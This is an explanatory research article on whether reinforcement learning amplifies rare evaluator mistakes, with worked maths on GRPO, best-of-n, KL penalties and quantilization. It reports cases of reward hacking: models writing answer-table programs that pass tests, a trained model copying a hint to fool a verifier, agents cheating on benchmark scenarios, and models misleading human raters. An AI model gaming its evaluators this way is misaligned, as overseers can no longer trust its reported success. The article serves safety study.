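# Do rare evaluator mistakes matter once strong optimizers exploit them?

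## What is the disagreement about?

Developers build AI language models in two broad stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, the model writes outputs, an evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The evaluator may be a person, a second model that predicts people's judgements, a set of software tests, a fixed rule or another AI model acting as a judge. All of these make mistakes. For example, people sometimes approve false answers that sound confident, and software tests sometimes pass programs with bugs.

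Some researchers think reinforcement learning will find an evaluator's rare mistakes and make them common, because it is in effect a search for outputs that score well. Others think the mistakes are too few and too scattered to shape what a model learns, and that ordinary features of training keep the model from learning to exploit them.

In this debate, the policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The base policy is the same model before reinforcement learning. The true reward is the score an output would get from an evaluator that made no mistakes. Developers usually cannot compute the true reward, or cannot afford to, so they train on a cheaper and less reliable evaluator.

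### How an evaluator's verdicts train a model

Suppose a developer is training a model to write short programs, and one prompt asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers from smallest to largest. The evaluator runs three tests: the function must turn [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3], turn [5, 4] into [4, 5], and return an empty list unchanged. A program that passes all three tests earns a reward of 1, and any other program earns 0. Real training sets look much like this. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on MBPP, a public collection of Python tasks with an average of 3.1 tests per task.

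Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and they call an evaluator that checks outputs automatically a verifier. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe the usual loop. The policy writes several programs for one prompt, and the verifier gives each a 1 or a 0. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each program with the rest of its group:

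advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes a program more likely the next time the prompt comes up, and a negative advantage makes it less likely. The adjusted policy then generates the next batch.

Suppose the policy writes eight sorting programs. Two are correct and pass, five fail, and the last one deletes repeated numbers before it sorts, so it turns 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2. This last program is wrong, but it passes because none of the three tests contains a repeated number. The mean reward is 3/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each failing program gets about −0.77. The wrong program is reinforced exactly as much as each correct one, because the algorithm uses only the verdicts. If all eight had passed, or all eight had failed, every advantage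 would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the batch.

Many qualities have no automatic test, such as whether a program is easy to read. For these, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out its standard form in three steps:

- People write good answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
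- People look at pairs of outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. The reward model is a network that gives every output a single number, and the difference between two numbers predicts which output a person would pick. In the most common version, a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison.
- A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the reward model's score.

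In the coding case, a reviewer might prefer a short, tidy sorting function that wrongly deletes repeated numbers to a clumsy one that works. Such a mistake can enter RLHF when the reviewer misjudges the program or when the reward model mispredicts which program the reviewer would prefer.

Both methods can include a KL penalty. KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the base policy's, and the penalty grows with that movement. Liu and colleagues explain that a policy that maximizes the reward model's score without any such restraint may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the output of runaway training: repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that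 is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer. Lambert says that most RLHF systems use the penalty as of 2026.

The penalty is largest when the policy puts a lot of probability on outputs that the base policy would almost never write. A string of nonsense that fooled a reward model would therefore incur a large penalty. The penalty would be small for the program that deletes repeated numbers if the base policy already wrote it fairly often, because the penalty depends on distance from the base policy, regardless of whether the output is correct. Developers also choose how large the penalty is, and some set it to zero, as Zhang did.

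### Kinds of mistakes

A false positive occurs when an evaluator accepts an output that fails the intended task, such as the sorting program that deletes repeated numbers. The output itself is an accepted error. A false negative occurs when the evaluator rejects an output that does the task. For example, if the testing software read only code inside a marked block, it would reject a correct sorting function that the policy had written outside the block.

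A single batch gives several error rates, depending on what one divides by. In the batch of eight programs, one in eight outputs was an accepted error. The false-positive rate, usually defined as the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts, was one in six. Among the programs that earned a reward, one in three was wrong. Someone who calls an evaluator's mistakes rare may mean any of these rates.

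It also matters how a mistake depends on the output. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. A random error is equally likely for all correct outputs, and equally likely for all wrong ones. Suppose a fault in the testing machine reverses one verdict in fifty, whatever the program. Some wrong programs will earn a reward by luck, but no particular kind of wrong program will do so reliably, and the policy cannot learn to cause the fault.

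A systematic error recurs whenever the prompt or the output has a certain property. For example, the three sorting tests accept the program that deletes repeated numbers every time the policy writes it. Zhang calls such an error "a standing reward for a specific wrong program on a specific task". Systematic errors can also be false negatives, as when the testing software rejects correct code because it ignores anything outside a marked block. The policy can learn to put its code inside the block, and the error then stops.

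The dispute is mostly about exploitable errors, which are systematic false positives whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. Suppose the prompt shows the three tests as examples. The policy could then pass by writing a program that looks up the three expected answers in a table instead of sorting. The same trick works for any task that shows all its tests. If the policy occasionally writes such programs, training can make them more frequent.

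A bug could also make the testing software accept any program containing one particular string of forty random characters. This mistake is just as systematic, but a policy that never produces the string gains nothing from it. Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends on the policy as well as the evaluator, so an audit of the evaluator alone cannot show whether it is.

The answer table is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the evaluator's reward in ways that do not serve the intended task. The program that deletes repeated numbers looks more like an ordinary bug. The wrong programs that Zhang studied were of this second kind and read as sincere but incorrect attempts. Both kinds matter to the dispute because training reinforces whatever the evaluator accepts, but they support different conclusions about what a model has learned.

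### Three meanings of "rare"

An error rate describes a particular set of outputs, and training changes which outputs the policy produces, so a rate measured before training may not hold afterwards. Gupta and Joshi found that almost every published error rate for verifiers comes from a fixed set of outputs, while the outputs a verifier checks during training keep shifting. "Rare" can therefore mean at least three things.

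A mistake can be rare among ordinary outputs, such as those of the base policy. An auditor measures this by sampling typical programs and checking the verdicts by hand. A mistake can also be rare among prompts, for example if only a few tasks in the training set have tests weak enough to let a given wrong program through. Finally, a mistake can be rare among the outputs that the policy produces after training.

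Two evaluator mistakes can rank in opposite orders on these quantities. For example, a training set might contain coding tasks that come up equally often and all display their tests. On one task in a hundred, the tests fail to catch programs that delete repeated numbers, and the base policy writes such a program on a fifth of its attempts at that task. Answer tables pass on every task, but the base policy writes one only once in 10,000 programs.

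| | Deleting repeated numbers | Answer table |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the tests accept it | 1 in 100 | all |
| Share of the base policy's outputs that are accepted errors of this type | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Largest share that training could produce | 1 in 100 | all |

At the start, the first mistake is twenty times as frequent as the second, the answer table. An auditor who sampled a thousand of the base policy's programs would probably find the first and miss the second. Yet the first can never account for more than one output in a hundred, while the answer table could in principle account for every output. These are only upper limits, and training has come near them in some experiments but not in others.

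Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic problems with a verifier that wrongly accepted answers close to the correct one. The share of wrong answers that the verifier accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. In the same experiments, an error with a very low initial false-positive rate ruined the model's performance entirely. The researchers had planted these errors, whereas Zhang used the flaws already present in the MBPP tests and found that rewarded errors did not become more frequent over 400 training steps. Zhang's main model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

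Some figures exist for the third sense in finished models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that records how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while models from several other developers scored above 10%. Gray Swan warns that even a small rate adds up because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. At 0.8%, a thousand opportunities would yield about eight cases. However, the scenarios are Gray Swan's own, and the figures do not measure how often evaluators rewarded cheating during these models' training.

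### The two positions

Pessimists start from the claim that evaluators' mistakes have a pattern. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an influential statement of this position in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Yudkowsky wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best prediction of their ratings includes the errors. A model that learned to produce whatever raters score highly would then mislead them wherever doing so raised its score. Ajeya Cotra adds that a model which understands how its developers train it may come to do whatever earns reward, which Cotra calls playing the training game. On this view, a low error rate at the start is little reassurance, because optimization moves the model towards the errors and a more capable model can reach more of them. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, defended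 a similar view in public lectures in November 2026. According to the summary in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), current training produces models that want high scores, and penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.

The optimistic position starts from how developers train language models. Pretraining already gives a model a good grasp of what people mean by a request, and reinforcement learning then makes a comparatively small adjustment. Most rewards go to outputs that really do the task, so the intended behaviour is the simplest thing for training to strengthen. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out, and a KL penalty discourages strange outputs that would fool the evaluator. Alex Turner adds that reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it and need not become something the model seeks. Developers can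 also correct the evaluator when they notice a problem. A reader's comment on Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) quotes Pope's advice, "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". Pope called alignment "basically solved" in an October 2023 debate recorded in Shapira's *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*. Nora Belrose, who wrote *AI is easy to control* with Pope, wrote in a discussion of *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope and Belrose* that their arguments apply well beyond language models, as long as developers align a system by adjusting its internal workings directly. Zack Davis has written a series of dialogues in which a character makes much of the optimistic case.

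Optimists and pessimists can agree that some models sometimes cheat and that most rewards go to good work. They disagree partly over what "rare" means. Optimists tend to point to how seldom evaluators make mistakes on ordinary outputs, and pessimists to how common those mistakes could become after training. The rest of the disagreement is about four questions of fact.

The disagreement is about whether optimization amplifies an evaluator's mistakes. Optimization reinforces every error the evaluator accepts, but it reinforces correct outputs equally, and those are usually more numerous at the start. The pessimistic view therefore holds only if some further condition makes errors a larger share of the outputs.

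One disagreement is whether KL penalties and pretraining keep optimization from amplifying rare evaluator mistakes. A KL penalty, which penalizes distance from the base policy, should work well against bizarre outputs. It may do much less against mistakes the base policy already makes, or against deceptions that look like normal human writing.

Part of the disagreement is about what a model learns from the errors that do get rewarded. A coding model rewarded for submitting tables of answers might learn one narrow trick, it might learn to pass tests by any available means, or it might still try to write working programs in nearly every new situation. All three are consistent with the same rewards, so we can't tell from the rewards alone which is true.

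One disagreement is about whether rare evaluator mistakes do more harm as policies become more capable. A stronger policy can find outputs that trigger these mistakes and that a weaker one would never produce, and it can write errors that are harder to spot. But it can also solve more tasks properly, so it has less to gain from cheating, and developers can use stronger models to build better evaluators.

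## How can optimization make a rare mistake common?

Accepted errors earn the same reward as correct answers, so their importance depends on whether they become a larger share of the outputs. Selection is the easiest case to start with because it leaves the model unchanged.

### Keeping whatever the evaluator accepts

Suppose a policy gets a task right on 20% of its attempts and makes an error that the evaluator accepts on 1%. The evaluator rejects the other 79%. If the developer keeps only accepted outputs, 21 of every 100 remain and one of those is wrong, so accepted errors rise from 1% of outputs to 4.8%. Correct answers also become almost five times as frequent, so there are still 20 of them for every error.

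Now take a hard task, on which only 0.1% of the policy's outputs are correct and 1% are still errors that the evaluator accepts. Of every thousand outputs, eleven pass and ten of those are wrong, so errors make up 91% of accepted outputs. The evaluator's mistakes are no more frequent than on the easy task, but correct answers are much rarer.

Drawing more samples does not help. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a system that draws n independent outputs and submits one of the accepted ones at random. Let a be the chance that a single output is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. Then:

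probability of submitting a correct answer = (a ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The second factor is the chance that at least one sample passes, and it approaches 1 as n grows. The ratio a ÷ s is therefore the upper limit, however many samples are drawn. It is 95% on the easy task and 9% on the hard one.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed the effect on HumanEval, a public set of short programming tasks. They sampled at least 200 programs per task from most models, used the standard tests as the evaluator, and checked the programs that passed against a much larger test suite. The more attempts they allowed, the more often the program that passed was wrong. Although each attempt is independent of the last, this happens because easy tasks produce a passing program within a few attempts, so the later successes come mostly from hard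 tasks, where passing programs are more often wrong.

The same thing happens in a set with equal numbers of the easy and hard tasks above. If the developer draws one output per task, 9% of the accepted outputs are wrong. If the developer keeps drawing until every task has an accepted output, half of the accepted outputs come from hard tasks, and 48% of the total are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. For all four models they compared, it was five or fewer, even if computing was free.

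Developers also train models to imitate the outputs that pass filters like this. A model that imitated these outputs perfectly would go from 1% errors to 91% on the hard task in one round. Further rounds would change nothing, because the evaluator would already accept everything the model wrote.

### Picking the highest score

Many evaluators give each output a graded score. Best-of-n sampling, a common way to use these scores, draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Errors and correct answers no longer have to get the same score, so selection can change their ratio.

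Suppose each draw has a probability e of producing an error that scores above every honest answer. Best-of-n then returns an error whenever at least one turns up:

probability of returning an error = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

The table below uses e = 0.1%. For comparison, its last column shows what happens if 5% of the policy's outputs are correct answers that score above the error and everything else scores below it.

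| Outputs drawn | Error returned, if it outscores every honest answer | Error returned, if 5% of outputs are correct and outscore it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 63% | practically never |

The two errors start out equally rare, and a little selection makes both more common. Heavy selection then makes one the usual result and eliminates the other. Iyengar proves more generally that as n grows, the chance of returning a correct answer approaches the share of correct outputs among those at the top of the evaluator's scale, so the evaluator's accuracy at lower scores stops mattering.

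Some scoring errors are therefore harmless, however large they are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator that overrates every output by the same amount. It still ranks the outputs correctly, so best-of-n picks the same ones as it would with true scores.

How often the top-scoring answer is right can vary a lot between tasks. Iyengar tested choosing the answer scored highest by Weaver, which combines many weaker evaluators. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, that answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when AI judges accepted or rejected the answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, worse than when a single judge's verdict was used.

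Selection can also act on a model's instructions. Wahi reports that an automated system revised a model's prompt to increase an AI judge's approval rate. After one revision, the judge approved 80.0% of the model's explanations, up from 23.1%, because the model now used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The model's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change.

Best-of-n can make a rare mistake common without moving very far from the base policy in KL divergence. The divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for 16 draws and 5.9 nats for 1,000.

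### How much a lone success counts

Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, so it also matters how strongly each accepted output pushes on them. In GRPO, the algorithm described in the previous section, this depends on how many outputs in the group pass. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that when a share p of the outputs passes, the advantages reduce to:

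accepted output: √((1 − p) ÷ p)

rejected output: −√(p ÷ (1 − p))

GRPO reinforces successes most strongly on prompts where they are rare, which is sensible if the successes are real. When one output in eight passes, its advantage is √7, or 2.65, compared with 0.38 for each passing output when seven in eight pass.

On the hard task above, ten out of eleven accepted outputs are wrong. Only 8.5% of groups of eight contain an accepted output. In the other groups every program fails, so the policy learns nothing from them. If a wrong program is the only one in its group to pass, it gets an advantage of 2.65. That is as much positive weight as seven correct answers to an easy prompt get together, at 0.38 each.

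The push on the prompt grows as the error spreads, until four of the eight outputs pass. At that point, each passing output has an advantage of 1, for a total of 4. The push then shrinks, reaching zero when all eight pass.

This weighting changes how much each prompt influences training, but within a prompt it gives accepted errors and correct answers the same weight. In Mroueh's idealized analysis, where the policy can set the probability of every output freely, training multiplies the base policy's probability of each accepted output by the same factor. This would preserve the ratio of accepted errors to correct answers, as filtering does. Real training adjusts parameters in small steps, and the ratio can move either way.

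### When errors gain on correct answers

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when training makes errors more common. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance probability in infinitely small steps, with no KL penalty. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an output, and let q be the share of accepted outputs that are errors, such as the 4.8% and 91% above.

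Any group of outputs has a direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of its probability fastest. Call this direction c for correct answers, h for accepted errors and r for rejected outputs. If training moves the parameters by a small step v, the log-probability of a group changes by the dot product of v with the group's direction. Errors therefore gain on correct answers when

(h − c) · v > 0

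The step v is the one that raises total acceptance fastest, which is an average of c and h weighted by how often the policy produces each group:

v = p[(1 − q)c + qh]

Probabilities add up to one, so whatever accepted outputs gain, rejected outputs lose. This gives a second expression for the same step:

v = −(1 − p)r

Multiplying the first expression by (1 − p) and the second by p, then adding them, gives

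v = p(1 − p)[(1 − q)c + qh − r]

Putting this into the condition for errors to gain gives the rate at which the log odds of an accepted output being an error change:

rate = p(1 − p) × [(h − c) · (c − r) + q‖h − c‖²]

The share of errors grows when the bracket is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the term q‖h − c‖² "hack bias". It arises because errors are rewarded too, so they pull the parameters in their own direction, in proportion to their share of accepted outputs. The term is never negative, and it grows as errors become more common if the directions stay the same.

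They call the other term, (h − c) · (c − r), "correctness-to-hack leakage". It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected outputs also favour errors over correct answers. For example, suppose most rejected sorting programs are long, correct ones are shorter, and the answer tables from the previous section are shorter still. Learning to write shorter programs would then help the answer tables most. Leakage is negative when correct answers differ from rejected outputs in ways that errors do not share. If correct programs compare numbers, but rejected programs and answer tables do not, learning to compare numbers helps the correct programs.

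In the simplest case, a policy chooses among one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected output. Each has its own adjustable number, and a softmax function turns the three numbers into probabilities. The leakage is then −1 and ‖h − c‖² is 2, so the bracket is 2q − 1 and the error gains only if q is above one half.

Gradient training raises each accepted output's number in proportion to how often the policy produces that output. On the easy task, the correct answer comes up twenty times as often as the error, so its number rises twenty times as fast. The error's probability still rises at first, because both outputs take probability from the rejected one, but its share of accepted outputs falls from 4.8% towards zero if training continues long enough. On the hard task, the error is the more common accepted output, so its share rises from 91% towards 100%. In this model, gradient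 training therefore leaves a smaller share of errors among accepted outputs than filtering does when correct answers are in the majority, and a larger share when they are not.

The threshold of one half applies only when there is a single correct answer. Suppose the 20% is divided equally among thirty different correct programs, each with its own adjustable number. Each correct program then has a probability of 0.67%, so a single wrong program at 1% gets a larger push than any of them. With k equally likely correct answers, the threshold in the formula becomes 1 ÷ (k + 1), which is 3.2% for thirty. The error's share is 4.8%, so it grows. An error that always takes the same form can therefore outgrow correct answers that vary. This example overstates the danger for a real language model, because the model's probabilities for similar correct programs depend on shared parameters, so reinforcing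 one also reinforces the others.

### What shared parameters change

A neural network uses the same parameters to compute the probability of every output, so an update that makes one program more likely also changes the probability of other programs with similar features. Training on programs that the evaluator judges correctly can therefore make a program that it misjudges more likely.

Moya and colleagues showed this in a small simulation with eight prompts. Each prompt had 16 correct answers, 16 accepted errors and 16 rejected outputs. The policy had only four adjustable parameters, each setting the weight of one output feature. Correct answers and errors had the same average on the first feature, but on the second, errors averaged +1 and correct answers −1. The verifier accepted two thirds of the initial policy's outputs, and 30% of those were errors.

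The researchers then varied only the rejected outputs' average on the second feature. The thresholds in the table follow from the growth condition at the start of training.

| Rejected outputs' average on the second feature | Leakage | Hack bias | Share above which errors gain | What happened to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | +1 | 1.2 | none needed | rose briefly, then fell |
| −0.5 | −1 | 1.2 | 25% | rose, then fell |
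| +0.5 | −3 | 1.2 | 75% | rose throughout |

Rejected outputs receive no reward, but their average on the second feature determined whether a 30% minority of errors would grow. When that average was −1.5, moving away from the rejected outputs meant raising the feature, which favoured errors. An average of +0.5 favoured correct answers instead. The errors' starting share also mattered. With the rejected average at −0.5, errors were expected to grow only if they started above 25% of accepted outputs, and a policy that started at 10% became steadily more correct.

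In the middle row, correctness improved for a while even though correct answers made up a shrinking share of accepted outputs, because total acceptance rose enough to compensate. Correctness fell only once the rise in acceptance no longer made up for the shrinking share. The reward rose throughout, and Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, one cannot detect such a decline from the training record alone.

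When an error starts out very rare, so that q is close to zero, hack bias almost disappears and the outcome depends mainly on leakage. The error can then become more frequent relative to common correct answers only if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected outputs favour the error even more. Some errors may well meet this condition, such as false answers that people reward for their confident tone. There is no obvious reason why an ordinary bug would meet it, which may be why the flawed test suites in Zhang's experiment did not make wrong programs more frequent.

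A rare error can also become common by way of hard prompts. The answer table might be rare across the whole training set but still be the only output that passes on the hardest tasks. Training would reinforce it there because no correct programs would be available to reinforce instead. If the network represents "write a table of the expected answers" as one habit, the table would become more likely on easy tasks too. The growth condition accounts for this because its groups pool outputs from all prompts.

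Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a real language model with about half a billion parameters. The model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

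In this run an error took over almost completely, but it was not rare to begin with. The researchers had first trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct and 30% copied the hint, so the two behaviours were about equally common at the start. The experiment is good evidence that an error can displace correct answers from that starting point when it is easier to produce, but it does not show that an error can do so when it starts as one output in ten thousand.

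### What the worst case looks like

The results so far concern particular forms of training. A more general question is whether a low error rate ever guarantees a good policy. Theorists measure how far a policy falls short by its regret, the gap between its true reward and that of the best possible policy.

Suppose a reward model is right on 99.9% of the base policy's outputs. The other 0.1% have a true reward of 0, but the model gives them 1. The best correctly scored output has a true reward of 0.9. The average error on the base policy's outputs is 0.001, yet a policy that maximizes the reward model's score always chooses one of the misscored outputs, so its regret is 0.9. Fluri and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch.

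A low enough average error guarantees low regret when the set of outputs is fixed and finite and the test data include every output. The regret of a policy that maximizes the learned reward is at most the average error divided by the rarest output's share of the test data. If that share is 0.1% and the average error is 0.001, the bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing. A language model can write so many different texts that the rarest one's share is very close to zero, and no achievable average error would be low enough to make the bound useful.

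Guarantees for learned rewards therefore depend on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the outputs a policy might produce. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) assumes that rewards are bounded and that the true reward function is among those the developer could have learned. Even under these assumptions, reward estimates can be poor for outputs that the preference data cover badly, and those estimates can mislead a policy that optimizes too hard.

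One remedy is to distrust estimates where data are sparse. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares a greedy policy, which ignores uncertainty in the estimated rewards, with a pessimistic one, which accounts for it. The pessimistic policy is harder to implement, but its guarantee requires only data that cover the best policy, whereas the greedy policy's guarantee requires data that cover all the policies under consideration.

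Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it picks the better of two outputs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) finds that accuracy alone is not always enough to predict how much a policy will over-optimize. This is unsurprising if most test comparisons involve ordinary outputs, because the optimized policy may produce unusual ones.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved starker results for an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. In some states the reward is corrupt, meaning that the reward the agent observes differs from the true one. For a language model, one can think of each state as a possible output.

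If the true rewards and the corruption could take any form, no agent can be sure of doing well. For every world in which the observed rewards are accurate, there is another that looks identical to the agent but in which the true rewards are reversed. Any agent's worst-case regret is then at least half of the largest possible. Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since observed rewards need not have any connection to true ones in such a setting. They therefore add assumptions that make the agent's task much easier:

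- Only a limited number of states are corrupt, and the designers may have made some others safe.
- The agent can reach every state and can stay in any state it likes.
- High true rewards are plentiful. For example, at least half of the states outside the safe set have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

Even then, they show that an agent that maximizes observed reward can have nearly the worst possible regret. Their proof needs only two corrupt states, which are enough for an average regret of 0.999 out of a maximum of 1 if there are 1,000 states outside the safe set. An agent that knows about the corruption and tries to infer the true rewards can do just as badly, because it has no evidence about which states are corrupt.

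This result describes the worst case, in which the state the agent ranks highest is a corrupt one. An evaluator's mistakes need not fall on the states a policy prefers, and Everitt and colleagues point out that such a coincidence would be very unlikely if corruption were scattered at random. However, an error that raises a state's reward to the maximum puts that state at or near the top of the agent's ranking, wherever the error occurs. In their example of a boat-racing game, an agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets for points and lost every race.

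The same paper shows that the loss depends heavily on how strongly the agent optimizes. A quantilizing agent picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of looking for the single best state. Under the same assumptions, with 0.1% of states corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97 and the agent's average regret is at most about 0.06. At least 3% of states have true rewards that high, so a random pick will land on a corrupt state no more than about one time in thirty. Corrupt picks account for about 0.03 of the regret bound, and settling for less than the maximum reward accounts for the other 0.03.

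This protection works only if good states outnumber corrupt ones near the top of the scale. They do not on the hard task at the start of this section, so an agent that picked at random among accepted outputs would still choose an error 91% of the time.

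## How much does a KL penalty limit exploitation?

Developers of language models have more often restrained optimization with a KL penalty than by quantilizing. For a single prompt, the KL divergence of a policy π from the base policy π₀ is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) ÷ π₀(y))

where the sum runs over every possible output y. If the policy always wrote one output that the base policy wrote once in a million attempts, the divergence would be ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats.

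### The price of a rare exploit

With a penalty, training maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

so β is the price of one nat, in units of reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy under this objective. Raising the probability of an output y changes the objective at the rate

r(y) − β × [ln(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)) + 1]

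where r(y) is the output's reward. At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every output, because otherwise the policy could gain by moving probability from one output to another. Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing one output's probability by another's cancels Z. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use the result to compare any two outputs:

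odds after training = odds under the base policy × exp(difference in reward ÷ β)

Suppose the outputs that use an exploit have a total base probability of one in a million and score 1 point higher than honest answers, which all score the same.

| β | Odds of the exploit against an honest answer | Share of outputs that use the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00015 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1/13.8, or 0.072 | 1 | 50% |
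| 0.05 | 485 | 99.8% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the exploit's share of outputs from about one in fifty to nearly all, because that share depends exponentially on 1/β. The switch happens near β = 1/13.8, where the penalty for using the exploit every time, β times 13.8 nats, equals the 1 point the exploit gains.

The formula gives more reason for optimism when a verifier's only scores are 1 and 0. For any β above zero, correct answers and accepted errors then keep the base policy's proportions, as in Mroueh's idealized analysis. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when β is zero, the objective does not refer to the base policy. A policy that wrote only accepted errors would then score as well as one that wrote only correct answers. Even a small penalty makes the base policy's proportions optimal, although it may be too weak to matter during training.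 On a hard task, those proportions can still mean that most accepted answers are errors, since the penalty does not distinguish accepted errors from correct answers.

### What a limit on KL guarantees

Real training may stop well short of the best policy, so it is useful to have a guarantee that holds for any policy, however the developer trained it. Let e be the base policy's probability of using an exploit and p the trained policy's. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits KL divergence into a part that depends only on the totals for two classes of output and a part that depends on changes within each class. The second part is never negative, so

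KL ≥ p × ln(p ÷ e) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − e))

Expanding the logarithms turns the right-hand side into p × ln(1/e), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. That entropy is at most ln 2. If the policy's KL divergence is at most K nats, then

p ≤ (K + ln 2) ÷ ln(1/e)

For the one-in-a-million exploit, a limit of 1 nat keeps p below 12%, but a limit of 10 nats allows up to 77%. Solving the inequality exactly gives 9.5% and 76%, so the simpler formula is only slightly looser. For an exploit that the base policy uses 1% of the time, the formula allows up to 37% at 1 nat and sets no limit at 10 nats.

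Policies trained on reward models often move about that far. In an experiment in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025), penalized policies ended 9 to 12 nats from their starting point. At such distances, the bound still rules out exploits that require hundreds of nats, but it barely limits one-in-a-million exploits.

Developers also tend to report KL as an average over prompts. An average of 1 nat could mean that the policy has moved slightly on every prompt, or that it always uses the one-in-a-million exploit on 7% of prompts and has not changed on the rest.

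### Stricter limits than KL

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization in 2016. A quantilizing language model would sample from, say, the best-scoring 1% of the base policy's outputs, keeping their relative probabilities. No output could then become more than 100 times as likely as before, so the one-in-a-million exploit would have a probability of at most one in 10,000.

This quantilizer's KL divergence from the base policy is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. A KL limit of 4.6 nats alone would give much weaker protection than the quantilizer does, because KL averages the logarithms of the probability ratios. A policy could make one exploit hundreds of thousands of times as likely and stay within the limit by changing little else.

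In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) recommend an intermediate measure, chi-squared divergence. It averages the probability ratio itself over the policy's outputs and subtracts 1, so it grows much faster than KL when the policy favours outputs that the base policy almost never writes. The quantilizer only just satisfies each of the limits below, but the limits allow very different policies.

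| Limit | Highest probability it allows for a one-in-a-million exploit |
|---|---|
| No output more than 100 times as likely as before | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | 1% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 38% |

Stricter limits also hold back good outputs. If the base policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the quantilizer can succeed at most 1% of the time. Quantilization therefore suits tasks that the base policy already does fairly well.

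Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for chi-squared divergence. Let r be the correlation between the evaluator's reward and the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and let χ² be the policy's chi-squared divergence. Measuring each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy,

gain in true reward ≥ (1 ÷ r) × [gain in evaluator's reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

For example, if r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the evaluator's reward rises by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. Rare mistakes of ordinary size hardly lower the correlation, so with this kind of limit, a low error rate on the base policy's outputs gives some protection after training.

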